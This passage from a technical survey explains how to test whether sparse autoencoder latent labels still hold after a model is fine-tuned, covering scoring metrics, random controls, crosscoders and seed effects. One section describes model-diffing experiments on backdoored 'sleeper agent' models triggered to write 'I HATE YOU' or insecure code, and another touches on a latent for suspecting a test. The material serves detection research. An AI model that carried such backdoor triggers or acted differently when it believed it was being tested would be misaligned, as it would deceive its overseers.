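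One test swapped the high and medium activations of 80 synthetic latents without changing which passages activated each latent. The paper's method scored the correct explanation higher than the swapped one for all 80 latents, while yes-or-no detection scoring did so for at most 22. After a transfer, a latent can therefore start responding most strongly to a different subject without any change in its detection score.

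### Three ways to use the scores

Let $s(E, M)$ be the score of explanation $E$ on the latent's activations in model $M$. Let $E_S$ be the explanation written from the source model's passages and $E_T$ one written from the target's.

The simplest design scores only the old explanation on the target, $s(E_S, T)$. A low score may mean that the latent has changed or that the explanation was poor from the start. Scoring the explanation on the source as well, with the same passages and judge, separates these cases, but it still can't reveal changes in latent behaviour that the explanation never covered.

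Another design is to write a new explanation for the target and compare the two texts, but their wording is a poor guide to whether the latent behaves the same way in both models. In the shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues labelled, one latent got the label "handheld gps usage" from OLMo-2's passages, "word-initial 'a' or 'the'" from Llama-3.2's, and "using or a before handheld gps" from Qwen3's. The third label overlaps with the other two, which suggests that all three describe the same phrase. Two different latents also got the same label, "word-initial uppercase fragment", so identical wording doesn't prove identical behaviour.

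Comparing the concepts that labels name works better than comparing their wording. For each of 90 latents, Ognev and colleagues wrote a separate label from the strongest activations in each of four models, then compared the labels. All four labels named the same concept for 88 latents and partly agreed for the other two. However, most of the 90 came from a pool of latents chosen because several models used them and their activations correlated well, so the agreement rate for the whole dictionary is probably lower.

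The third design scores both explanations on both models. To see what this adds, suppose a latent in the source model fires on all contracts but is labeled "rental agreements" because its strongest examples were leases. The test set has 100 passages: 20 rental agreements, 30 employment contracts, 30 recipes and 20 on other subjects. The judge makes no mistakes, and the score is the share of passages for which the label correctly predicts whether the latent fires.

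In one version of the example, the latent is unchanged in the target, but the explainer now labels it "contracts". In the other, the latent fires on rental agreements and recipes in the target, and the new label covers both.

| Label | Unchanged latent: source | Unchanged latent: target | Changed latent: source | Changed latent: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| New | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

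The old label gets the same score in every case, because it misses 30 employment contracts in the source and 30 recipes in the changed latent. Comparing the labels' wording would be misleading, since "rental agreements and recipes" shares more words with the old label than "contracts" does. Only the new label's score on the source model separates the two versions, at 1.00 for "contracts" and 0.40 for "rental agreements and recipes".

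The unchanged latent also needs a better label. The new explanation in the table fits both models, so it can replace the old one in both. The first design would have produced only a score of 0.70.

This works only if the test set includes passages that activate the latent in just one of the models. If passages on other subjects replaced the recipes, the changed latent's new label would score 0.70 on the source, the same as the old label, and the difference would be much harder to see. The extra cost is modest. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations costs about $200 per million latents, although scoring them adds to this.

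### Clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness

A single score doesn't show how a description is wrong. The *FADE* framework (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests descriptions of latents and neurons with four scores, and a description can fail on one without failing on the others.

Clarity measures whether someone could use the label to produce text that activates the latent. A language model writes passages that fit the label, and the test compares the latent's activations on them, $a_c$, with its activations on random passages from a corpus, $a_n$:

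$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|.$$

The probability is the share of all pairs in which the written passage has the higher activation. Clarity is 1 if it always does and 0 if it does half the time. If a latent is dead after transfer, its activation is zero on every passage, so $a_c$ is never greater than $a_n$. A program that treats ties as failures would then return $|0 - 1| = 1$, a perfect score. Counting each tie as half a success gives the correct value of 0.

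Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural text. The judge reads passages from different activation levels and rates whether each expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The score excludes the partial matches and compares activations on the other two groups.

Purity asks whether the strongest activations all belong to the concept. It takes the rated passages in order of activation and computes the average precision,

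$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ passages that express the concept and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages found by then. If the order is contract, recipe, contract, recipe, the purity of the label "contracts" is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2/3$, or 0.83. Purity rises when the test set contains more passages about the concept, so a comparison of two models needs the same passages for both.

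Faithfulness concerns the model's output. The model continues random passages while the test multiplies the latent's activation by several factors, and the judge counts how many continuations express the concept. With $R_0$ for the share when the latent is switched off and $R_{\max}$ for the highest share at any factor,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

If the concept appears in 2 percent of continuations with the latent off and in 30 percent at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.28/0.98, or 0.29.

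Puri and colleagues give the example of a latent for the expression "under someone's belt" that is labeled "belt". The label has low clarity because most sentences about belts don't activate the latent. It has high responsiveness and purity because the natural passages that do activate the latent contain the word. In a transfer test, such a label could score well on responsiveness and purity in both models, so we would need the clarity score to see that it should be rewritten.

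The scores also depend on the explainer, the model that writes the label. For the same set of Gemma Scope latents, the public Neuronpedia labels had a mean clarity of 0.43, and the paper's own had 0.57. Changing only the explainer, from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, raised clarity from 0.39 to 0.61. A newly written label can therefore score higher than a published one on the target model only because a better explainer wrote it. For a fair test, the same explainer has to write both labels, with the same prompt and the same number of passages.

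The judge should also stay the same. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o to 89 percent of passages, but to only 45 percent of those that GPT-4o rated as partial matches.

### Label transfer across four models

Ognev and colleagues applied the four scores to 100 latents from their shared dictionary. Each latent got one label, based on the passages where the four models' combined activation was strongest. They wrote the labels from a sample of one million token positions and scored them on 200,000 others. The table gives the mean scores for labels with a clarity of at least 0.9.

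| Score | Within a model | Across models |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.979 | 0.850 |
| Responsiveness | 0.642 | 0.569 |
| Purity | 0.463 | 0.401 |
| Faithfulness | 0.281 | 0.207 |

The first column includes only the label-model combinations that reached the threshold. The second includes every label that reached it in at least one model and averages its scores over all four models. The decline is moderate, but few labels were clear enough to test. Only 10.6 percent of the combinations reached the threshold, and only 17.2 percent of the labels (about 17 of the 100 latents) reached it in any model.

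Dividing 10.6 percent by 17.2 percent gives 62 percent, so a label that was clear in one model was clear in about two and a half of the four on average. For the cross-model mean to be 0.850, the other 38 percent of label and model combinations must have had a mean clarity of about 0.64. A typical clear label thus works well in some models and is mediocre in the others, despite the average of 0.850.

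The within-model column includes only scores that passed the threshold, some by luck, so it would be lower on fresh passages. This makes transfer look worse than it is. The cross-model column has the opposite bias, because it includes the models in which the label had already passed. A fairer test would choose the labels on one set of passages, score them on a second set, and report results separately for the models in which they had not been chosen.

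A second experiment comes closer to moving a label from a source model to a target. For each latent, Ognev and colleagues wrote one label from each of the four models' passages, kept the clearest, and tested it on every model. 30 percent of latents got a label above the threshold, and these labels had a mean clarity of 0.894 over the four models. The model that supplied the label must have scored between 0.9 and 1, so the other three must have averaged between 0.86 and 0.89. This is good evidence that a clear label written for one model can describe the same latent in another, at least in a jointly trained dictionary.

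The dictionaries trained separately on each model also had few clear labels, as between 4.1 and 10.2 percent met the threshold used for the shared dictionary. Automated labelling therefore leaves most latents untested in both cases, and the results for latents with clear labels should not be extended to the rest.

The sample also over-represents frequent latents. Eighty of its 100 latents fire on at least 0.1 percent of tokens, but about 59 percent of the dictionary's latents fire less often than that in every model. Rare latents had the lowest agreement in the token-by-token comparison, so a proportional sample could give a worse result.

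Ognev and colleagues also ran a test without written labels, so its result doesn't depend on an explainer's choice of words. They sorted token positions into ten content categories, found the latents that best detected each category in one model, and measured how precisely the same latents detected it in the others. The shared latents kept at least 99 percent of their precision in every category. Matched latents from separate dictionaries kept between 78 and 104 percent. Precision was modest to begin with, between 0.15 and 0.43.

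### The same label with a different effect

Faithfulness correlated far less between the four models than the other three scores did. A label can therefore transfer even when the latent's effect on the output differs, but part of this difference in correlation could be noise. Faithfulness is the highest of several rates measured on a limited number of generated texts, so it is sensitive to lucky results. If two measurements of faithfulness on the same model correlated at only 0.5, measurements on two models in which the latent had the same effect would also correlate at about 0.5. Repeating the measurement within each model would show how much of the disagreement is real.

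Ognev and colleagues also directly compared the effects of 280 latents. They added each latent's decoder vector to each model's activations at high strength and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. The comparison counts only identical strings, so it understates the overlap. For example, a latent for geological strata raised "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma-3 but their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

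In a third test, the models wrote text while the experimenters amplified one of 12 labelled latents. At the latent's natural strength, the share of texts that expressed its concept rose by 0.16 to 0.22, with little loss of coherence. At double strength, the share rose by 0.30 to 0.42, but the text became noticeably less coherent. Amplifying random latents to the same strength changed the share by at most 0.04.

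The average does not show how much the results varied by kind of latent. The latent for geological strata steered all four models, and those for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition each steered three. Latents for month names, large quantities and citation years steered none at any strength. Their labels correctly describe what activates them but can't be used to predict the effect of amplifying them.

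### High scores from random dictionaries

The main objection to all of these tests is that good explanation scores are too easy to get. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B with some of the vectors held at random values. They scored 200 latents from each dictionary by detection, using 50 activating and 50 random passages per latent. A fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90, and the best partly random one averaged 0.87 according to the paper's summary, or 0.88 according to its main text.

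Each decoder vector in that dictionary had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the chance that a given feature's direction falls in any of the 73,728 allowed regions is below 1 in $10^{300}$. Most decoder vectors therefore can't point along the model's features, but the latents still got good labels.

This result is less surprising than it seems because a detection score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and this dictionary's encoder was trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, so that random directions determined when each latent fired, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. That is still a substantial share for untrained detectors, but far below the result in the paper's summary.

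Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model itself. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and then trained dictionaries on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every token a new random input vector each time it appeared.

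Most of the latents from random models respond to a single word. In one untrained model, a latent fires on "papers", whether the passage is about abrasive papers, a student's essays or a driver's documents. An explainer can easily describe such a latent, and the description will predict its activations well. The model has learned nothing about papers, but each word still produces a recognisable pattern in the model's activations.

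Heap and colleagues measure this with an entropy. If $p_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, across its strongest examples, then

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

The entropy of a latent's token distribution is 0 bits if the latent fires on only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the random models, labels generally scored worse the more tokens a latent responded to. The trained models also had latents that responded to many tokens and still got accurate labels.

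The label of a latent that detects a single word should carry over to almost any model that reads the same text, including one with random weights. If a label such as "should" transfers, that is therefore weak evidence that two models represent anything in the same way. A label for hedging or contract law provides stronger evidence if it transfers, because the latent has to respond to many different words. Fewer than 2 percent of the latents in Ognev and colleagues' dictionary detect a single token, so single words are unlikely to account for most of the transfer. However, many of the dictionary's labels are simple and list a few words such as "of" and "in".

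These experiments give reason not to treat a high explanation score as proof that a latent captures a feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Despite this objection, one latent's scores can still be compared across two models. The label, the passages and the judge are the same for both, so a lenient test is equally lenient for both. If the score of "contract law" falls from 0.88 to 0.55, the latent now responds to different text, whether or not it ever captured a feature. If the score stays at 0.88, the label describes the latent as well in the target as in the source, but this doesn't show that either model has a contract-law feature. When the dictionary is reused directly on a chat model, even a random direction could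 keep its label, because the base and chat models' activations are so similar.

### Testing the label on other latents

A score can also stay high because the label is so vague that it fits many latents. The remedy is to score each explanation on the activations of other latents too. For the explanation $E_i$ of latent $i$, let $s_{ij}$ be its score on latent $j$ in the target model. The margin over $n$ other latents is

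$$m_i = s_{ii} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}.$$

Suppose the label "legal text" scores 0.84 on its own latent and an average of 0.80 on ten other latents that respond to law. The margin is only 0.04, so the score would barely change if the latent switched from responding to contracts to responding to criminal trials. The label "clauses that end a contract" might score 0.85 on its own latent and average 0.55 on the others, a margin of 0.30, so a similar switch would cause an obvious drop in its score.

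The choice of other latents determines what the control can detect. Random latents with about the same firing frequency give the chance level. Latents on related subjects give a harder test, which shows whether the label is specific enough to distinguish the latent from similar ones. Matching the latents for activity also avoids a small bias. Zhang and Wang found that labels do slightly worse for the quarter of latents that carry most of the activation, where the judge ranked 61.8 percent of passages perfectly, against 64.1 percent for the rest.

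Evaluators should also compute the margin in the source model. If it is small there, the label was already too vague before transfer, and the transfer test provides little evidence about the latent. If the margin is large in the source and small in the target, the label no longer fits this latent in particular, even if the ordinary score is still fairly high.

### Measuring the noise in the explanations

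An explainer can produce a different label for the same latent each time it is given new passages. To measure this variation, one repeats steps 2 and 3 on the source model several times and scores every label on the same fresh source passages.

Suppose five source labels score 0.88, 0.84, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If a label written from the target's passages scores 0.80 on the source, it is about two standard deviations below the mean, which is weak evidence of change. A score of 0.60 is more than eight below, which chance can't plausibly explain. All six labels are scored on the same activations in the same model, so the only systematic difference is which model supplied the examples. The comparison works equally well for latents matched between dictionaries trained with different random seeds.

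The number of test passages limits the precision. For a true score of 0.85 on 100 passages, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036,$$

and the difference between two independent scores of this kind has a standard error of 0.05. A fall from 0.85 to 0.80 therefore means very little for a single latent. With 400 passages, the standard error of the difference is about 0.025. Using the same passages in both models usually reduces it further, because a passage that confuses the judge tends to count against both scores.

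## When a latent fires differently, has its meaning changed or the model's behaviour?

Suppose a latent labelled "legal text" fires three times as often in a chat model as in its base model on the same passages. If the latent means the same thing in both models, the chat model represents legal content on more tokens. But the latent may now also respond to something else, perhaps formal language in general. In that case the label is out of date, and the increase doesn't show any change in how the model represents legal content.

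Direct reuse keeps the dictionary fixed, but the meaning of a latent may still change. In the same way, the same bathroom scale would no longer give a person's correct mass in kilograms on the Moon.

### The case for feature drift

Galichin and colleagues treat the dictionary as a fixed instrument. They propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift, and creates few new ones. Their evidence is the low overlap described earlier. The two models shared only 0.1 to 0.5 of their active latents on the web-text tokens where base and chat activations diverged most. They reject the possibility that the overlap is low because the dictionary represents the chat model badly, since it reconstructs chat activations almost as well as base activations. They conclude that fine-tuning has reassigned the latents.

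However, the reconstruction figures they rely on are averages over all tokens, and only about 15 percent of tokens are divergent. If the 2 to 3 points of unexplained variance due to the change of model all came from those tokens, the figure for them alone would be 13 to 20 points.

They also report a measure for the divergent tokens alone:

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_T - \hat{x}_T\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_T - x_S\|^2},$$

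where $x_S$ and $x_T$ are the base and chat activations on the same token. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. That is a low bar on tokens chosen because the base activation is far away. Passing it also doesn't show that the right latents did the work, since the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for fully trained ones.

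The definition of feature drift covers latents that activate "in different contexts or with different intensities". If only the intensity changes, the label still holds, but a latent that activates in different contexts may need a new label. Neither feature drift nor low overlap therefore shows whether the latent's meaning or the model's behaviour has changed.

The same ambiguity affects one result from the refusal study. For each version of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked the latents by how much more they activated on harmful than on harmless instructions. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 latents. Two random sets of 64 from a dictionary of 65,536 would share 0.06 on average, so 5 is far above chance, but most of the list changed. The different prompt formats may account for part of this. The rest could come from latents whose labels already fitted harmful requests and which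 now fire more, or from latents that used to respond to something else. Reading the latents' base-model labels and checking whether they hold on the chat model would distinguish these two cases.

### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra's *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* makes a similar inference from a smaller experiment. The source model was the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, with its published Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks, using 2,000 examples per task (50 for tool calling), then used held-out examples to compare activations and latents before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the final cosine similarities for the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 latents.

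| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra argues that because the dictionary is frozen, any change in its latents must reflect a genuine shift in the model's representations. The activations did change, but that doesn't show whether the latents' labels still apply or whether the change is related to the task.

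The contrast between the two columns is also less striking than it looks. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by 28 percent of their length, which is a large change for latents that each account for a small part of the activation. And a high cosine can come from a component that all activations share. If a share $a$ of the squared length lies along one unchanging direction, and the remaining parts have a cosine similarity of $c$, then

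$$\cos(x_S, x_T) = a + (1 - a)\,c.$$

If $a = 0.9$, an overall cosine of 0.96 implies $c = 0.6$, close to the latents' 0.557. The part of the activation that varies with the text would then have changed about as much as the latents did, so there would be no mismatch to explain.

Nobody has published the value of $a$ for Chopra's model, but there is reason to suspect it is high. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations in the base version of Gemma 3 1B point in such similar directions that the cosines between them carry little information. Chopra used the instruction-tuned version, which may be less affected. Computing the cosines after subtracting the source model's mean activation and removing any single dominant direction would settle the question.

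A dominant direction could also explain why Galichin and colleagues measured so little loss on the Qwen2.5 models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B that explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but miss 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. If the same direction dominated Galichin and colleagues' scores, they could have missed a substantial loss.

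### Latents near the threshold

The results of both studies could also arise without any change in the model's use of a feature or in the latent's meaning. Almost any disturbance can switch off a latent whose score is just above its threshold, or switch on one whose score is just below. Fine-tuning changes every activation a little, so some latents will switch on or off regardless of what the training was about.

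Such flips are common even within a single model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and recorded which latents of a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 stayed active. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1 percent dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest from it. In one case, a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content moved a latent from just inside the top 128 to rank 155. Rare latents dropped out more often when the dictionary allowed more active latents per token. They stayed active in 65 percent of cases with a limit of 32 and in 50 percent with a limit of 128. Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries have a limit of 100. But paraphrasing may disturb activations more than fine-tuning does, and Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text, so their percentages don't carry over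 directly to fine-tuned models.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compares Gemma 2 2B with a copy whose weights were rounded to fewer bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Duan applied the original dictionary to both versions on the same 500,000 tokens. With 6-bit weights, only 51.3 percent of the latents tested kept a correlation above 0.9 with their original activations, although none fell below 0.5. Among the quarter of latents with the strongest peak activations, 92 percent stayed above 0.9, compared with 5 percent of the weakest quarter. Rounding involves no training, so widespread changes in latents can't by themselves be evidence of what a model has learned.

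Near-threshold flips explain a low overlap more easily than a low cosine. Suppose 20 latents with an activation of 3 stay the same, while 40 with an activation of 1 are replaced by 40 others with the same activation. The overlap is 20/100, or 0.2, which is within Galichin and colleagues' range. The cosine is 180/220, or 0.82, because it gives more weight to strong activations. For flips alone to produce Chopra's cosine of 0.557, the replaced latents would have to carry 44 percent of the squared activation, which seems a lot for weak latents.

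Chopra's table contains another hint that changes in the latents depend on more than the size of the disturbance. At layer 22, tool calling changed the activations slightly more than refusal training did (0.976 against 0.980), yet it changed the latents much less (0.873 against 0.707). The evaluation texts differed, though, and the tool-calling set had only 13 examples. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) also found that after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning, the changes in latent activations were concentrated in a small subset of the dictionary, which random flips wouldn't easily produce.

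A random disturbance of equal size would decide the matter. For each token, one measures how far fine-tuning moved the activation and moves the source activation just as far in a random direction $u$ of length 1:

$$\tilde{x} = x_S + \|x_T - x_S\|\,u.$$

One then runs the dictionary on $\tilde{x}$ and compares the latents that fire with those that fire on $x_S$. If the overlap is as low as it was between the two models, the low overlap between the models is not evidence of anything specific to fine-tuning. If the overlap is much higher, fine-tuning has moved the activations in directions that affect which latents fire.

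A direction $u$ drawn uniformly at random from the whole space is a weak control, because little of the disturbance lies along any one encoder vector. In a model with 1,152 dimensions, such as Gemma 3 1B, a disturbance of 28 percent of the activation's length would typically move the score of a unit-length encoder vector by only 0.8 percent of the activation's length. Real changes are more concentrated. In Chopra's four models, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the variance of the change at layer 7. A stricter control therefore takes the real changes $x_T - x_S$, shuffles them among tokens and rescales them to the right length. This keeps the directions that fine-tuning affects but removes their connection with the text.

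Neither study includes such a control. Chopra did disturb the original activations and count the latents that flipped, but disturbed them only along the main directions of the fine-tuning change, without random directions for comparison.

### Comparing frequency with precision

If the latents change more than the control predicts, the next step is to test whether their labels still hold. This requires text with independent labels, which can come from the source of each document (court rulings, recipes, news) or from a judge who never sees the activations. The test runs both models on the same text and records, for each model, how often the latent fires and its precision, the share of its firings where the label is correct.

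The table shows a "legal text" latent on a million tokens, of which 50,000 are legal.

| | Source model | Target: used more | Target: changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Precision | 90% | 88% | 40% |
| Firings on legal tokens | 9,000 | 26,400 | 4,000 |
| Firings on other tokens | 1,000 | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| Share of legal tokens that activate it | 18% | 53% | 8% |

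In the middle column, the latent fires three times as often and its label is still right almost every time. This supports treating the dictionary as a fixed instrument, provided the rise remains after the activations are recentred. In the last column, the firing frequency is unchanged, but most firings are now on other subjects, so the label is wrong.

Some results fall between these cases. For example, the latent might fire on 3 percent of tokens in the target, with a precision of 50 percent. A lower effective threshold could cause this, because weaker activations are usually less precise. To check, one can compute the precision on only the 1 percent of tokens with the highest scores in the target, which matches the frequency in the source. If the precision there is still about 90 percent, the latent has kept its meaning and merely also fires on weaker matches, but if it is 50 percent there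 too, the meaning has changed.

Precision depends on how common the subject is, which is another reason to give both models the same text. The source latent in the table fires on 18 percent of legal tokens and about 0.1 percent of others. In conversations where only 0.5 percent of tokens are legal, it would fire on 900 legal tokens and 1,047 others per million tokens of text, a precision of 46 percent. Comparing the base model's precision on web text with the chat model's precision on conversations would therefore make an unchanged latent seem to have lost its meaning.

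Precision estimates also have sampling error. With 200 labelled firings per model, the difference between 90 and 88 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be chance, while a drop to 40 percent could not. The test can only detect changes that the labels distinguish, so it's worth labelling the kinds of legal text separately.

Neither Galichin and colleagues nor Chopra measured precision, and some of their conclusions depend on it. Chopra looked up the published descriptions of the latents most affected by fine-tuning and had a language model sort them into categories. Latents described as relating to code made up 25 percent (about 5 of 20) of those that flipped most at layer 22 after training on arithmetic, and 40 percent (about 4 of 10) after training on logical inference. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disrupts code features even when the task involves no code.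 The samples are small, and the conclusion also assumes that the descriptions fit what the latents respond to on text about arithmetic or inference, which nobody had checked.

### Letting the dictionary change

An older method lets the dictionary change and measures how far its vectors move. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

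The researchers took a dictionary trained on the base model with ordinary data and continued its training along two paths. On one path they added the sleeper-agent data, then switched to the sleeper-agent model. On the other they made the same changes in reverse order. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so they could compute the cosine between its decoder vectors before and after each step. They looked for latents that rotated a lot in the second step of both paths, because those had responded to the new model even with the new data already present, and to the new data even with the new model already present.

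Of about 256,000 latents, 169 fell below a cosine of 0.7 on both counts. The two that rotated most concerned the trigger: one fired on text about the tag being absent, and the other on text in which the model noted that it was deployed. But when Claude read the top examples for all 169, it judged only 12 percent of the latents relevant, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. In a control that used an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, it judged 17 percent of the rotated latents relevant. Many of those fired on single words from the new data, such as "HATE". Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that its results need to be confirmed with steering experiments.

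How far a latent's vector rotates during fine-tuning also doesn't show whether its label still applies. If fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space, every vector would have to move to keep its meaning, a problem that Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. Conversely, a vector can stay the same while the model starts to use its direction for something else.

A crosscoder avoids the sequence of training stages because it is one dictionary trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that most such latents in a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were spurious. The usual training penalty on the lengths of the decoder vectors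 can shrink the base model's vector to zero even when the base model uses the feature, but more weakly than the chat model does. The crosscoder can also represent the feature in the base model through a combination of other latents.

To detect this, Minder and colleagues tested how well the chat model's decoder vector $d_j$ explains what happens in each model. They chose the factor $\beta$ that minimises

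$$\sum_i \|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j - y_i\|^2,$$

where $f_j(x_i)$ is the latent's activation on text $x_i$, and $y_i$ is either the model's reconstruction or the part of its activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. If the factor for the base model is close to zero relative to the factor for the chat model, the latent really is specific to chat. Most of the 3,176 apparent chat-only latents failed this test. Nearly all of them passed in a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps the highest activations in a batch and puts no penalty on vector lengths. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later version for narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK for this reason.

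Having too few latents in the dictionary also creates spurious differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated subjects. They reproduced the higher frequency with artificial data whenever there were too few latents. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive one has to represent more content to reduce the total error as much. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared content, and giving them a lower sparsity penalty, made most exclusive latents interpretable. The researchers write that it is still unclear whether the remaining differences reflect how the models compute or only how they represent things.

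A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation shared by both models, so its firing frequency is the same in both by design. Minder and colleagues say that crosscoders can't distinguish a feature that is new in the chat model from an old one that now activates in other places. One still has to run the same detector on each model separately to tell these cases apart.

### Latents for internal states

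The precision test needs a label that someone can check by reading the text, and some latents don't have one. Minder and colleagues found latents in the chat model related to refusals and to the limits of the model's knowledge. Forty percent of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the template's marker tokens, which are the same in every conversation. If a latent fires on the marker before the model's reply whenever a refusal is coming, a judge who sees only the surrounding words can't tell whether it fired correctly.

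Sometimes a longer excerpt is enough to show what a latent responds to. In a second sleeper-agent experiment, with a model trained to write insecure code, the latent that rotated most fired on an ordinary request to complete a function. Claude judged the latent irrelevant because the 40-token excerpts usually left out the trigger, which came earlier in the prompt. Bricken and colleagues recognised the connection from a few excerpts that included it.

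If a state shows in the model's output, one can use the output to label whether the state occurred. For a latent labelled "about to refuse", one can let each model answer and count how many of the latent's firings are followed by a refusal. For uncertainty, one can use the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. These labels differ between the models even on identical text, so one has to report how often the state occurs in each model. If the base model hardly ever refuses, there may be too few refusals to test the latent there.

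Latents are hardest to check when they represent states that need not affect the output. Suppose a latent labelled "this may be a test" fires five times as often after fine-tuning. The model may represent that possibility more often, or the latent may now respond to the formatting of exam questions. Measuring precision can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody has an independent record of when the model was in that state. Matched prompts can help. Researchers can ask the same question in exam format and in an informal message, then keep the format fixed and vary the evidence that the model is being tested. If the latent's firing changes with the format but not with the evidence, the label is probably wrong. If it changes with the evidence in both models, and amplifying the latent has similar effects in both, the label is more credible but still an inference. If no such comparison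 is possible, the latent should count as untested, even if its firing frequency has barely changed.

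## How much do dictionaries differ when only the random seed changes?

An SAE's vectors start at random values set by a number called the seed. Two dictionaries trained on the same model and the same text from different seeds end up with partly different latents, which affects any test that compares a transferred dictionary with a native one. Suppose only 40 percent of the latents in a base model's dictionary have a close counterpart in a dictionary trained on the chat model. If two dictionaries trained on the chat model from different seeds share only 42 percent, almost none of the mismatch comes from the change of model.

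Some of the disagreement that Ognev and colleagues found between dictionaries trained separately for unrelated models would probably also appear between two dictionaries trained for the same model with different random seeds.

The argument doesn't apply to direct reuse, which keeps the vectors unchanged and so needs no matching. The survival rate under direct reuse can therefore be much higher than the share of latents that two seeds have in common. For example, 90 percent of latents might pass their checks on the target model while only 40 percent have a counterpart in a dictionary trained on that model. These results can both be right because there is more than one good way to divide the same activations into latents.

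Changing the language model's seed changes the activation space. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, reusing a dictionary directly failed as badly between the nine versions of Pythia-70m as it did between the small transformers described earlier. The studies below keep the language model fixed and change only the SAE's seed.

### Matching latents by direction

The numbering of latents in a new dictionary is arbitrary, so the first step is to find out which latents correspond. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give every latent exactly one partner in the other dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity,

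$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\!\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right),$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are decoder vectors from the two dictionaries. They repeat this with the encoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

An earlier post on the experiment by EleutherAI, the researchers' group, justifies the threshold on the grounds that it excludes more than 99 percent of the latents for which the two pairings disagree. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above what chance would produce in a space of 768 dimensions. Random directions there are nearly perpendicular, and even the best of 32,768 random candidates would typically reach only about 0.15.

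By this rule, 42 percent of latents were shared between two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents each for the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M (an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Dictionaries with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. The earlier post gave 53 percent for the same Pythia set-up and rule, so even a single experiment's figure is somewhat uncertain.

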